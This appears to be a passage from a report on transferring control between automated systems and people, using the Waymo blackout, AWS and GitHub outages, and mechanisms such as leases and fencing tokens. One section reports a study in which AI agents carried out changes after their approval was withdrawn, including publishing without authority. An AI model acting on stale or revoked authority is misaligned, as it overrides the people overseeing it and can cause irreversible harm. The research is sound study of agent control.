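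A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that crossing is safe and waits at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company adopted these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

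Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 17:00, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. The table combines the company's filing with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on fire, police and emergency records.

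| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 12:00 | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars keep crossing the junctions |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
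| 17:32 | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car that is completely blocking Grant Avenue |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The dispatchers also had to wait. Between about 15:00 and 20:00 they called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue. His texts, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprinted, suggest that nobody told him promptly when the service stopped. At about 20:24 he was still asking whether the cars were off the roads.

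Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. At a city hearing in March 2026, its managers said they had kept it running so that passengers could reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

### Differences between the accounts

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 23:00, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both say that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but that figure must count stops rather than cars. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since Waymo says the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic and by other drivers.

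In more than 96 per cent of those stops, the cars resumed driving on their own. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. Waymo's spokesman told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more. The city's records show that responders moved at least four, and the city thinks the true number is higher because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot, which does not account for the retrievals.

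The accounts also differ on when the trouble began. Firefighters had to move the car at the substation at about 14:20, nearly three hours before the surge that Waymo describes. The company may be right that most cars were coping then, but the queue for remote help can't explain every obstruction.

The peak in reports after 17:55 is consistent with Waymo's account, because suspending a taxi service stops new trips but doesn't remove the cars already on the street. Still, a city official who heard at 17:55 that Waymo had suspended service could easily have assumed the roads were about to clear.

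### Why the requests arrived together

Companies can plan for requests that have separate causes. Suppose a fleet sends an average of 10 requests a minute, each for its own reason, such as a double-parked van or a confusing detour, and the company has enough staff to answer 16 a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 16 will arrive in about 3 per cent of minutes, and any queue will soon clear. Over half an hour, the fleet will send about 300 requests, and 95 per cent of the time the total will be between 265 and 335.

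Requests are no longer independent in a blackout, because every car meets the same problem. Suppose requests rise to 20 a minute and stay there, while staff answer 16 a minute. The queue grows by 4 a minute, so after half an hour 120 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 7.5 minutes while staff answer those ahead of it. If the requests were independent, the cars would practically never send 600 in half an hour, as they do here.

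The delay also continues after its cause ends. If power returns and requests fall back to 10 a minute, the staff can reduce the queue by only 6 a minute, so they need another 20 minutes to clear it.

These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published the real ones. A real queue could grow faster, because a car that waits in traffic can stop other cars, which may then ask for help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that images of the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others.

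Software agents can produce the same surge. If the payments database fails, separate agents watching checkout, refunds and receipts may all page the engineer at once. She then has to work out that the three alarms have the same cause. The Kiro team's shared record was meant to spare its engineers this work.

### Five remedies

The table shows five remedies applied to the invented example. For triage, 2 of the 20 requests each minute are assumed to be urgent, for instance because the car is blocking an ambulance.

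| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Answering 4 more requests a minute stops the queue growing; answering 16 more also clears it in ten minutes | Most of the extra staff have little to do on ordinary days |
| Triage | Urgent requests wait less than a minute, while others wait 8.6 minutes instead of 7.5 | The queue is just as long |
| Wider discretion for each car | If cars ask a quarter less often, requests fall to 15 a minute and no lasting queue forms | Cars may cross where a person would have told them to wait |
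| One decision for the whole fleet | One answer replaces hundreds | One mistake affects every car |
| A safe default | The queue stays, but the waiting cars block nobody | A car in heavy traffic may have nowhere to go |

Adding staff is the most obvious remedy but probably the least efficient. KQED reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. That may be enough on a normal day, and Waymo's managers said they could add more when demand rose, but they wouldn't say how many they had added since the blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

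Triage is cheaper, but it depends on information that a car may not have. A car waiting at a dark signal may not detect an ambulance two streets away, but the dispatcher on hold knows exactly where it is. Staff therefore need to use dispatchers' calls to change the order in which they answer the cars. When robotaxis block one another, staff also have to free them in the right order, which Smith thinks may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system, but gave few details.

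William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, favours giving the cars more discretion. He told the Chronicle that they could have avoided the traffic jams if Waymo had let them proceed without confirmation. Waymo's report that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day partly supports his view. But the company hasn't said how many of those crossings a remote worker approved first, so the total doesn't show how safely the cars would have crossed on their own.

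When the same answer applies to every car, a single decision for the fleet seems the best remedy. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. It has also added an alert that warns staff of sudden increases in requests about dead signals. If both had existed on 20 December, someone might have marked the region soon after the surge began. A fleet-wide decision would still need exceptions, because police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and cars should not have treated those as four-way stops.

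The first, second and fourth remedies in the table need a working connection between the cars and the company. Smith says a power cut could also disable wireless communications, in which case only the car's discretion and its default behaviour would help. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

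When a car can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. For four years, Smith has pushed for the industry's standard to set a minimum for how safe that state must be. He says a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to take over. A better default would be to pull over, or to turn away from the blackout before reaching it. Turning away early matters because a car already in gridlock may be unable to do either.

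Waymo and the city disagree about whether regulators should require such plans. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address. The city wants every company to write an emergency plan scaled to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies and test the plan with them. The city has the stronger case, because the blackout delayed an ambulance and two fire crews, and a larger fleet in an earthquake could do much more harm.

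### California's rules for taking control

California had already passed AB 1777, a law on how first responders could take control of driverless cars, in 2024. It came into force on 1 July 2026. In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted regulations to implement the law, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law gives emergency staff three ways to intervene (Counsel Stack, *California § 38751*, 2024).

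| Power | Who may use it | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the company, by phone or through the car's voice link | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | The company's remote operator | 30 seconds to answer, but none for moving the car |
| Declare an emergency zone | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | The company | Two minutes to tell the fleet to leave or avoid the zone, but none for clearing it |
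| Use the manual override, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | The responder, who moves or immobilises the car | None |

In the first two cases, the responder gives orders to the company, which controls its cars. The remote operator who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responder directs, or let the responder move it. The DMV's regulations distinguish two kinds of remote worker. A remote assistant gives the car guidance or a new goal, and the car drives itself. A remote driver does some or all of the driving. A firefighter's order to move a car may therefore pass through an assistant and the car's own software before the car moves. With the override, the firefighter takes control of the car directly.

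In the Grant Avenue fire, the city sent its first message at 17:32 and the first fire crew arrived at 17:36. Under the new law, Waymo would have had to instruct its fleet by 17:34, which could have kept other cars out of the street. It wouldn't have freed a car already stuck there, but a dispatcher could then have reached a person within 30 seconds instead of waiting on hold for ten minutes.

Answering that quickly shouldn't be hard. The 31 calls on 20 December took a total of two hours and 36 minutes over about five hours, so on average a dispatcher was on the line about half the time. A few people with no other duties could probably have answered nearly all of the calls immediately. According to SFCTA, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge that delayed its replies to the cars, which suggests that the calls and the cars' requests were competing for staff or attention.

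The ambulance crew needed somebody to move the car on the spot, so faster answers wouldn't necessarily have helped. Dispatchers first phoned about the car in the ambulance's way at 17:28, and by 17:55 they were asking when Waymo's field team would arrive. The override clause names police and firefighters but not ambulance crews, so a crew from a separate ambulance service might still have to ask the remote operator for permission.

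### What the rules leave open

The law lets many officials give orders but doesn't rank them. If a police officer tells the remote operator to keep a car still as a barrier and a firefighter says to move it, the operator has no rule for choosing between them. Under unity of command, both orders would go through the incident commander or someone the commander appointed. Cities could adopt that practice themselves, though a firefighter facing a blocked street would need an exception for immediate danger.

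The official sets a zone's duration at the start and can extend it later. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill instead required the official to tell the company when the emergency was over. The final version is safer in one respect, because people forget to send an all-clear, as the controller in Zurich found with his telephones. But a zone could expire during a long fire because nobody remembered to extend it.

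Cities also have to prepare. *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024), a press release from the office of the law's author, Assemblymember Phil Ting, describes the zones as opt-in. Once an official asks to start using them, a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a city that first asks during an earthquake may wait six weeks for it.

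The law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so a planned fireworks display doesn't qualify, even if the traffic afterwards blocks ambulances. The law also doesn't cover what happens when control returns to a car's software after an override. A firefighter who has driven a car round the corner needs to know whether it will then stay there or drive back towards the fire.

Penalties are another weak point. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, and it can't renew one unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on calls and overrides. Police can also issue a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty, according to the state assembly's paper. From 2028, another law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 if a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California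 Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance's delay would exceed that generous threshold, but the city's record of the blocked fire crew on Grant Avenue covers only ten minutes.

### The record since July 2026

Waymo's cars caused trouble again on 4 July, three days after the law took effect. Dozens were stranded in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Lurie cited reports that manual overrides "did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), which quotes the letter, doesn't explain what went wrong, and the Waymo statement it includes doesn't address the claim. If the reports are right, responders had the authority to move the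 cars but not the ability, the reverse of what happened at PocketOS.

The city arranged restrictions in advance for its Fleet Week in October. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, reports that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers in parts of the waterfront, and that much of the Embarcadero was off limits. Officials know a festival's streets and dates beforehand, so these restrictions are little evidence of how well a company would respond to an unexpected order within two minutes. Public accounts of officials using the emergency zones are hard to find.

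In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways over a different danger. It cited an "imminent hazard" after the company's cars had encountered construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). Under its 2018 regulations, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it could not have banned the cars from freeways alone.

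Companies must now also report to the DMV when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, including how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But this applies only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, so companies don't have to report a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives on. Companies would have had to report at most about 64 of the 1,593 stops on 20 December.

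## Keeping two parties from acting on the same system

A law or a spoken "you have command" can settle who may act, but it doesn't cancel an order already sent. The order may be waiting in a queue, crossing a congested network, or sitting in a paused program. If the payments agent orders a restart at 02:30 and the engineer takes command at 02:31, the restart may still happen at 02:32 without the agent having disobeyed anyone.

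Telling an agent that authority has changed helps. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks in which an agent prepared a change and then made it. The instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions.

| Model | Unauthorised changes without a notice | Unauthorised changes with a notice |
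|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 runs | 0 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked some of them. The middle column partly reflects the design of the test, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. Qwen's results with a notice are more relevant to a handoff. In 12 of its 15 unauthorised changes, Qwen had sent the order together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it, so no wording of the notice would have stopped those orders. When the service receiving the order checked the authority itself, it rejected every unauthorised change from all five models.

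### The two generals problem

Adding more confirmations can't provide certainty, as a well-known puzzle shows. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn", but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, so A needs to confirm that too.

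*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a paper on what computers in a network can know about each other, proves that no fixed number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some number is enough, and take the smallest. The general who sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. Zero messages can't work either, because B would never hear of the plan.

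Sending more copies of a message makes failure less likely. If the network loses one message in a hundred at random, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a million. But losses in an outage aren't random, because the fault that stops the first copy will probably stop the others. People in the same room avoid the problem because each can see that the other has heard, which is another reason for incident commanders to meet face to face.

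Command can pass safely without certainty on both sides if the agent stops first and the engineer starts only when she hears that it has stopped. If that message is lost, nobody is in command until somebody sends it again, but the two are never in command together. Starting before the agent stops would avoid this gap but risk having both in command at once.

This conflicts with the fire service's rule that command must never be vacant. Over an unreliable link, no procedure can guarantee that exactly one party is always in command, because one would have to stop at the same moment the other started, and the generals' problem prevents them from being sure they agree on that moment. For the payments database, a short gap with both sites closed is much safer than an overlap with both open, but a robot holding up a heavy load might need an overlap instead.

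### Leases

If the agent crashes, it can't report that it has stopped, and the engineer could wait forever. A lease solves this by granting authority that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea as a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. They wrote that with leases, ordinary failures slow the system down but don't make it give wrong results.

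Suppose the agent holds command on a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. If it crashes just after a renewal, the engineer waits a minute and then takes over without needing a reply from the agent. She should wait a few seconds longer in case the agent's clock runs slower than hers. A shorter lease would reduce the wait, but a brief network fault could then remove a healthy agent from command.

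A lease can fail because its holder may not notice that it has expired. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that takes a lease, pauses for longer than the lease lasts, and then carries on writing to a shared file. Programs sometimes pause for minutes to free unused memory, and the database HBase once had this bug. Checking the clock just before each write doesn't prevent this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write after the program sends it. Kleppmann cites an earlier incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

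*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this to AI agents under the heading "A lease is not write authority". When a lease expires, the scheduler may give the work to someone else, but the previous agent may still be running. An AI agent is particularly likely to still be working when its lease expires, because a language model may take a minute to produce its next step and a sub-agent may take ten.

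### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann proposes having the target system refuse late orders. Every transfer of authority comes with a number, called a fencing token, that is higher than the last. Each order includes its sender's token, and the target refuses any order whose token is lower than the highest it has recorded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* traces the method to Chubby, the Google lock service, which Burrows (2006) describes in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*. Chubby's locks are advisory, meaning a program can ignore them, so the extra check at the target matters.

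In a variant of the payments outage, the company lets the agent order a failover, which makes the backup database live, without asking anyone.

| Time | Event | Highest token at the backup database |
|---|---|---|
| 02:31:00 | The agent, holding token 7, orders the failover, and the network delays the order | 7 |
| 02:31:20 | The engineer takes command with token 8, and the command software registers 8 with the database | 8 |
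| 02:31:30 | She finds damaged records and orders the database to stay closed to payments | 8 |
| 02:31:50 | The agent's order arrives with token 7, and the database refuses it | 8 |

If the database doesn't check tokens, the failover goes ahead at 02:31:50 and customers start paying into a damaged ledger, 20 seconds after she ordered it to stay closed. The number on an order only helps if the receiving end checks it. Many systems can't do this themselves, so a company may have to put a gateway in front of them. The gateway checks only the orders that pass through it, so an engineer or agent with a password to the system itself can bypass it.

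Registering the new token at 02:31:20 is easy to overlook. In Kleppmann's version, the target receives a new token only when an order carrying it arrives. With that design, if the engineer had spent her first minute reading, the database's highest token would still have been 7, and it would have accepted the agent's late order. The command software should therefore register token 8 with every system involved before telling her she is in command. If a system doesn't respond, she should assume that old orders can still take effect there.

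The numbers must also never repeat or go backwards, even after a crash. Kleppmann criticises Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, because it gives each holder a random value, and random values don't show which came later. A counter on one machine isn't enough either, since that machine may fail. He concludes that a reliable counter probably needs several machines that agree on each number by vote.

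Fencing doesn't judge the order itself. A mistaken order from the engineer, with token 8, will go through.

### When a lease expires halfway through an action

A fencing token can also interrupt useful work. Suppose the agent is re-entering the 40 lost payments when a network fault prevents it from renewing its lease. The engineer takes command with a new token after the agent has entered 23, and the ledger rejects the other 17. This protects the ledger from a party that no longer has command, but it leaves the job unfinished. Whoever finishes it needs to know which 23 payments went in.

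*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent's authority expires mid-task, the agent may have to ask for permission again without anyone reconstructing what the permission was for. A permission can also remain valid after its task is finished. More frequent checks make this less likely, but they tire the people who approve requests, who may then grant broad, lasting permissions to stop the requests.

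The agent can avoid some interruptions by renewing its lease before a long step and by not starting a step it can't finish in the time left. The order of the steps affects what happens when an interruption does occur. If the agent closes the old site and then opens the new one, an interruption between the two steps leaves both closed, so customers can't pay but the ledgers agree. If it opens the new site first, the same interruption leaves both open.

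### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. "Close the old site" is idempotent because closing a closed site changes nothing, but "Charge the customer £30" is not. An idempotency key makes an order like the second one safe to repeat. The sender attaches a unique label to the intended action, and the receiver records each label it has handled. If a label arrives again, the receiver returns the original result without repeating the action.

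Keys are most useful when a request gets no reply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has permission to buy one item and whose request times out. The shop may already have completed the purchase, so a retry could buy a second item. Withdrawing the agent's permission prevents the retry but doesn't reveal whether the first request succeeded. With a key, the agent can safely repeat the request.

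The key has to identify the action rather than whoever performs it. If the engineer and the agent label the same lost payment differently, the ledger treats them as two orders and charges the customer twice. If the engineer used each original payment's number as its key, she could resend all forty payments after the interruption and the ledger would add only the missing 17. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) applies a similar rule to approvals. In its design, an approval carried out by a different agent or session still counts as the same approval, and a repeated request for confirmation must reuse the original record.

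An order with a key can still do harm if a copy arrives after the situation has changed. Repeating "Close the old site" immediately is safe. But if finance lifts its ban and the engineer reopens the site at 03:10, a delayed copy of the order would close it again unless the site recognises the key or rejects the outdated token.

### Conditional writes and the Kiro team's tracker

A conditional write takes effect only if its target hasn't changed since the sender last read it. Suppose the engineer and the agent both read version 12 of the payment settings, and the agent then changes them, creating version 13. If the engineer sends her change with the condition "only if this is still version 12", the system rejects it, and she has to read the new settings before trying again. The condition should test a version number rather than the settings' values, because a setting can change and then change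 back.

According to Somarouthu, the Kiro team uses a conditional write to a shared record so that ten agents file only one ticket between them. Each agent tries to claim the incident in the record, and the write succeeds only if nobody has claimed it yet. The other nine agents find the existing claim and don't file. A tracker of this kind needs a rule for an agent that claims the incident and crashes before filing, because otherwise no ticket gets filed. A lease would deal with that by making the claim expire after a set time, so that another agent could take over. The Kiro team has an easier problem than most, since 96.9 per cent of its agent's actions only read information.

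A conditional write can't detect withdrawn permission. Santos-Grueiro had agents fix software bugs and publish the result, but withdrew the approval to publish after the agent had read it. The code and its destination hadn't changed, so a check on those alone passed, and three of the models published in all twelve runs. When the approval was checked as well, no agent published without authority in the twelve corresponding runs. In eleven of them, the agent followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test site, for which it had separate permission.

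| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | A crashed agent keeping command for ever | A late order from a former holder |
| Fencing token | A late order from a former holder | A bad order from the present holder |
| Idempotency key | The same action happening twice | Two different actions that conflict |
| Conditional write | A change based on an outdated view | A change whose approval somebody has withdrawn |

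A company will usually need several of these measures together to avoid duplicated and contradictory actions, and none of them helps when nobody takes on a task.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 because one automated process overwrote the newer work of another. No AI agent was involved, but the same race could happen between an agent and an engineer. This account follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, with times in Pacific Daylight Time.

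DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into machine addresses. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines should share the traffic. Three others, called Enactors, work independently in separate locations to put the plans into the directory. AWS had three so that updates would continue if one failed.

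| Stage | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the current one, and starts work | |
| 2 | Falls far behind while it retries several entries | Applies a much newer plan to every entry |
| 3 | Reaches DynamoDB's main entry and overwrites the newer plan with its old one | Starts deleting plans that are long out of date |
| 4 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now the live one |

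At 11:48 pm, the directory entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia became empty. Deleting the live plan had also left the automation in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan and people had to repair it by hand. They identified the cause at 12:38 am and restored the directory information by 2:25 am.

The delayed Enactor checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer. That check was out of date by the time the Enactor wrote to the main entry. The plans already came in successive generations, so AWS had most of what it needed for a fencing token. If the directory had compared generations at each write, it would have rejected the old plan. Each update was also a transaction, so it took effect completely or not at all. This kept two Enactors from mixing their plans in one entry, but it did not stop an old plan from completely replacing a newer one.

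Expired leases then delayed the recovery. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that they timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no written procedure for this. At 4:14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again. A company that uses leases to give its agents authority should therefore keep the lease software independent of the systems the agents repair. Otherwise a large outage could end everyone's authority at once.

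Later that morning, another automatic system began removing healthy equipment from service because its health checks alternated between pass and fail. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic removals, which resolved the connection errors. They switched them back on at 2:09 pm, after the underlying fault had cleared. This handoff from automation to people and back worked partly because the engineers could switch off that function alone. AWS also turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Woods treats the outage as a benchmark case of failed coordination in layered systems.

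### GitHub's split database of October 2018

In the payments outage, the engineer's worst mistake would be to leave the company with two ledgers that disagree. GitHub, which hosts software code, ended up with conflicting records after automation moved its databases. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut the connection between its main East Coast data centre and the rest of its network for 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains why recovery took 24 hours and 11 minutes.

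GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to choose which database in each group accepted new data. Several copies of it ran in different places and elected a leader by majority vote, so that two copies couldn't issue conflicting instructions. When the East Coast data centre lost its connection, the copies elsewhere still had a majority. They chose West Coast databases to accept new data instead, and GitHub's applications began writing to them when the connection returned.

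The East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups. The West Coast was meanwhile taking new changes that the East Coast didn't have, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

The vote had worked, and Orchestrator had acted as configured. But a vote only decides who leads from then on, and the 954 changes had been accepted but not copied before the transfer. A fencing token wouldn't have saved them either, because although it can make a former leader refuse new data, it can't copy data that the leader has already accepted.

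| Time (UTC) | What people did |
|---|---|
| 22:54 | Engineers start to receive alerts |
| 23:02 | They find that many databases are in an unexpected arrangement |
| 23:07 | They lock the tools that release new software, to prevent further changes |
| 23:11 | The incident coordinator joins |
| 23:13 | They call in more database engineers |
| 23:19 | They pause some background jobs to protect users' data |

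By the time the engineers were working out how to return to the East Coast, the West Coast databases had taken almost 40 minutes of new data. The engineers decided to keep that data and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, even though the site would be unusable for many people in the meantime. GitHub lost no user data, but it had to reconcile some of the East Coast changes by hand.

If Orchestrator had waited a minute before moving the databases, the connection would have returned first and GitHub would probably have had a much shorter outage. If the data centre had really failed, that minute would have been wasted. Choosing how long to wait is like choosing how long a lease should last, and the right answer depends on how hard the transfer is to undo. GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from moving the leading role between regions. A company could likewise let its agent switch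 databases within one site but require a person to order any move across the country.

### Actions still running at a handoff

GitHub's missing changes show why a transfer has to deal with work already under way. A sensible sequence starts by stopping new actions. The outgoing party then lists everything still running, and the incoming party decides whether to finish, cancel or reverse each item. Finally, somebody checks the affected system to confirm the result. Stopping comes first because the list would be out of date immediately if the agent kept starting new actions.

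| Action under way in the payments outage | Decision | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the last transactions | Finish | Both databases end with the same transaction |
| A restart of the checkout server, waiting in a queue | Cancel | The queue is empty and the server hasn't restarted |
| The nightly backup, switched off to speed up copying | Reverse when the copying ends | A new backup succeeds and a test file can be restored from it |
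| A refund sent to the bank, with no reply | Unknown, so ask the bank with the original key | The bank reports the outcome |

Some actions can't simply be undone. Nobody can cancel an email that has arrived, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that withdrawing an agent's access can't recall information it has already passed on. A refund may be reversible only by charging the customer again, which is a new action with its own risks.

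The confirmation matters because a "cancelled" message can be wrong. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. In all of them, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. Some also repeated completed steps when a paused task resumed. The tests used small programs written to expose these faults, so they do not show how often the faults occur in practice.

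*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a similar sequence for withdrawing authority in a system that runs many agents. The software stops new work, cancels or contains running actions depending on their effects, and reports any agents it can't reach. It also records what finished before the withdrawal took effect, and calls a person if the process exceeds a time limit. In a handoff, the engineer should see the list of unreachable agents before she accepts command. AOS is only a proposed design, so its value in a real outage is unknown.

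### Withdrawing authority from an agent's helpers

An agent may have given work to sub-agents, scheduled jobs and other companies' services, and each can continue after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, withdraws its password and confirms that the program has exited. All three steps succeed, but a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker then acts on it.

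One protocol first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. It then puts a barrier at every system where an order could take effect, and accounts for messages travelling between systems. In simulated tests, runs that only cancelled the task or only withdrew the grant still let a late action through, while runs that also had the barrier refused it. Each arrangement was tested in only a handful of runs, but the results fit the reasoning behind fencing tokens.

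The protocol returns one of three results: the old authority can have no further effect, it still can, or nobody can tell. Zhu and Wang never count a timeout as success. If an outside service offers no way to check or block an order, the result stays "nobody can tell". This is more useful to the engineer than a confirmation that might be wrong, because she can phone the bank before she issues another refund.

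Withdrawing too much authority also causes harm. If the payments agent and the security team share a log-reading agent, and the engineer cuts off everything the payments agent used, the security team loses its log reader during the crisis. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing one particular delegation and leaving alone any agent that still has authority from someone else. Zhu and Wang add that such an agent must explicitly switch to its other source of authority, or it could continue the old commander's work while appearing to act under the new permission.

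Withdrawing approval may not stop an agent immediately when one service approves changes and another makes them. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permit, which the other service checks as it makes the change. If approval is withdrawn after the permit is issued, the permit can still be used until it expires. A company that uses ten-second permits should therefore wait ten seconds after withdrawing approval, plus a margin for clock differences, before it treats the agent as stopped.

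An engineer who gives work back to an agent also needs protection from that agent. *LeaseGuard* (2026) stops an agent with broad technical access from displacing another party's running work unless it has an override that specifies the task, the operation and the resource, works only once and expires soon. General permission to run commands isn't enough. A rule like this might have saved PocketOS's database if the cloud provider had treated a live database as running work.

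### Personal locks on physical equipment

Factories use a simpler method, called lockout, to stop a machine from starting while someone is working on it. Before a repair, workers shut the machine down and cut off its power at the breaker or valve. Each worker locks the breaker or valve in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key. They then try to start the machine to check that the power is off. If five people are working inside, nobody can turn the power back on until all five have removed their padlocks.

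The padlock does physically what a fencing token does in software. The machine won't start even if an operator in the control room doesn't know about the repair or sends a start command by mistake. A permit to work records the job, but someone has to read it. The padlock also prevents a robot or an AI agent that controls the plant from starting the machine, as long as the lock cuts the power and doesn't just send the controller a "do not start" message.

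When a repair continues into the next shift, the incoming worker normally puts on a padlock to keep the equipment off before the outgoing worker removes theirs. The overlap is harmless because both locks do the same job, whereas a gap could let someone start the equipment and kill a worker. Command is safer to hand over in the opposite order, with the outgoing party giving up authority before the incoming party takes it, because a gap in command is better than two people giving contradictory orders.

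Software teams can copy this. GitHub's engineers did something close to it when they locked their release tools at 23:07. In the payments outage, the engineer could place a named lock on the old site to block every restart, whoever orders it. The agent must not have permission to remove her lock, and a colleague who joins the repair should add another instead of relying on hers. Unlike a lease, the lock shouldn't expire. When a lease expires, its holder loses the power to act, which is usually safe, but if the lock expired, the agent could restart the site while she is still working on it.

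The drawback is that people go home with the key. When this happens in a factory, a manager confirms that the worker has left the site, tries to reach them, removes the lock, and makes sure they know it is gone before they start work again. A software lock needs a similar procedure. If an engineer falls asleep at 05:00 with the old site still locked, a second person should be able to remove the lock after trying to call her and checking what she was working on.

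## How much command agents are given, and how current tools pass it back

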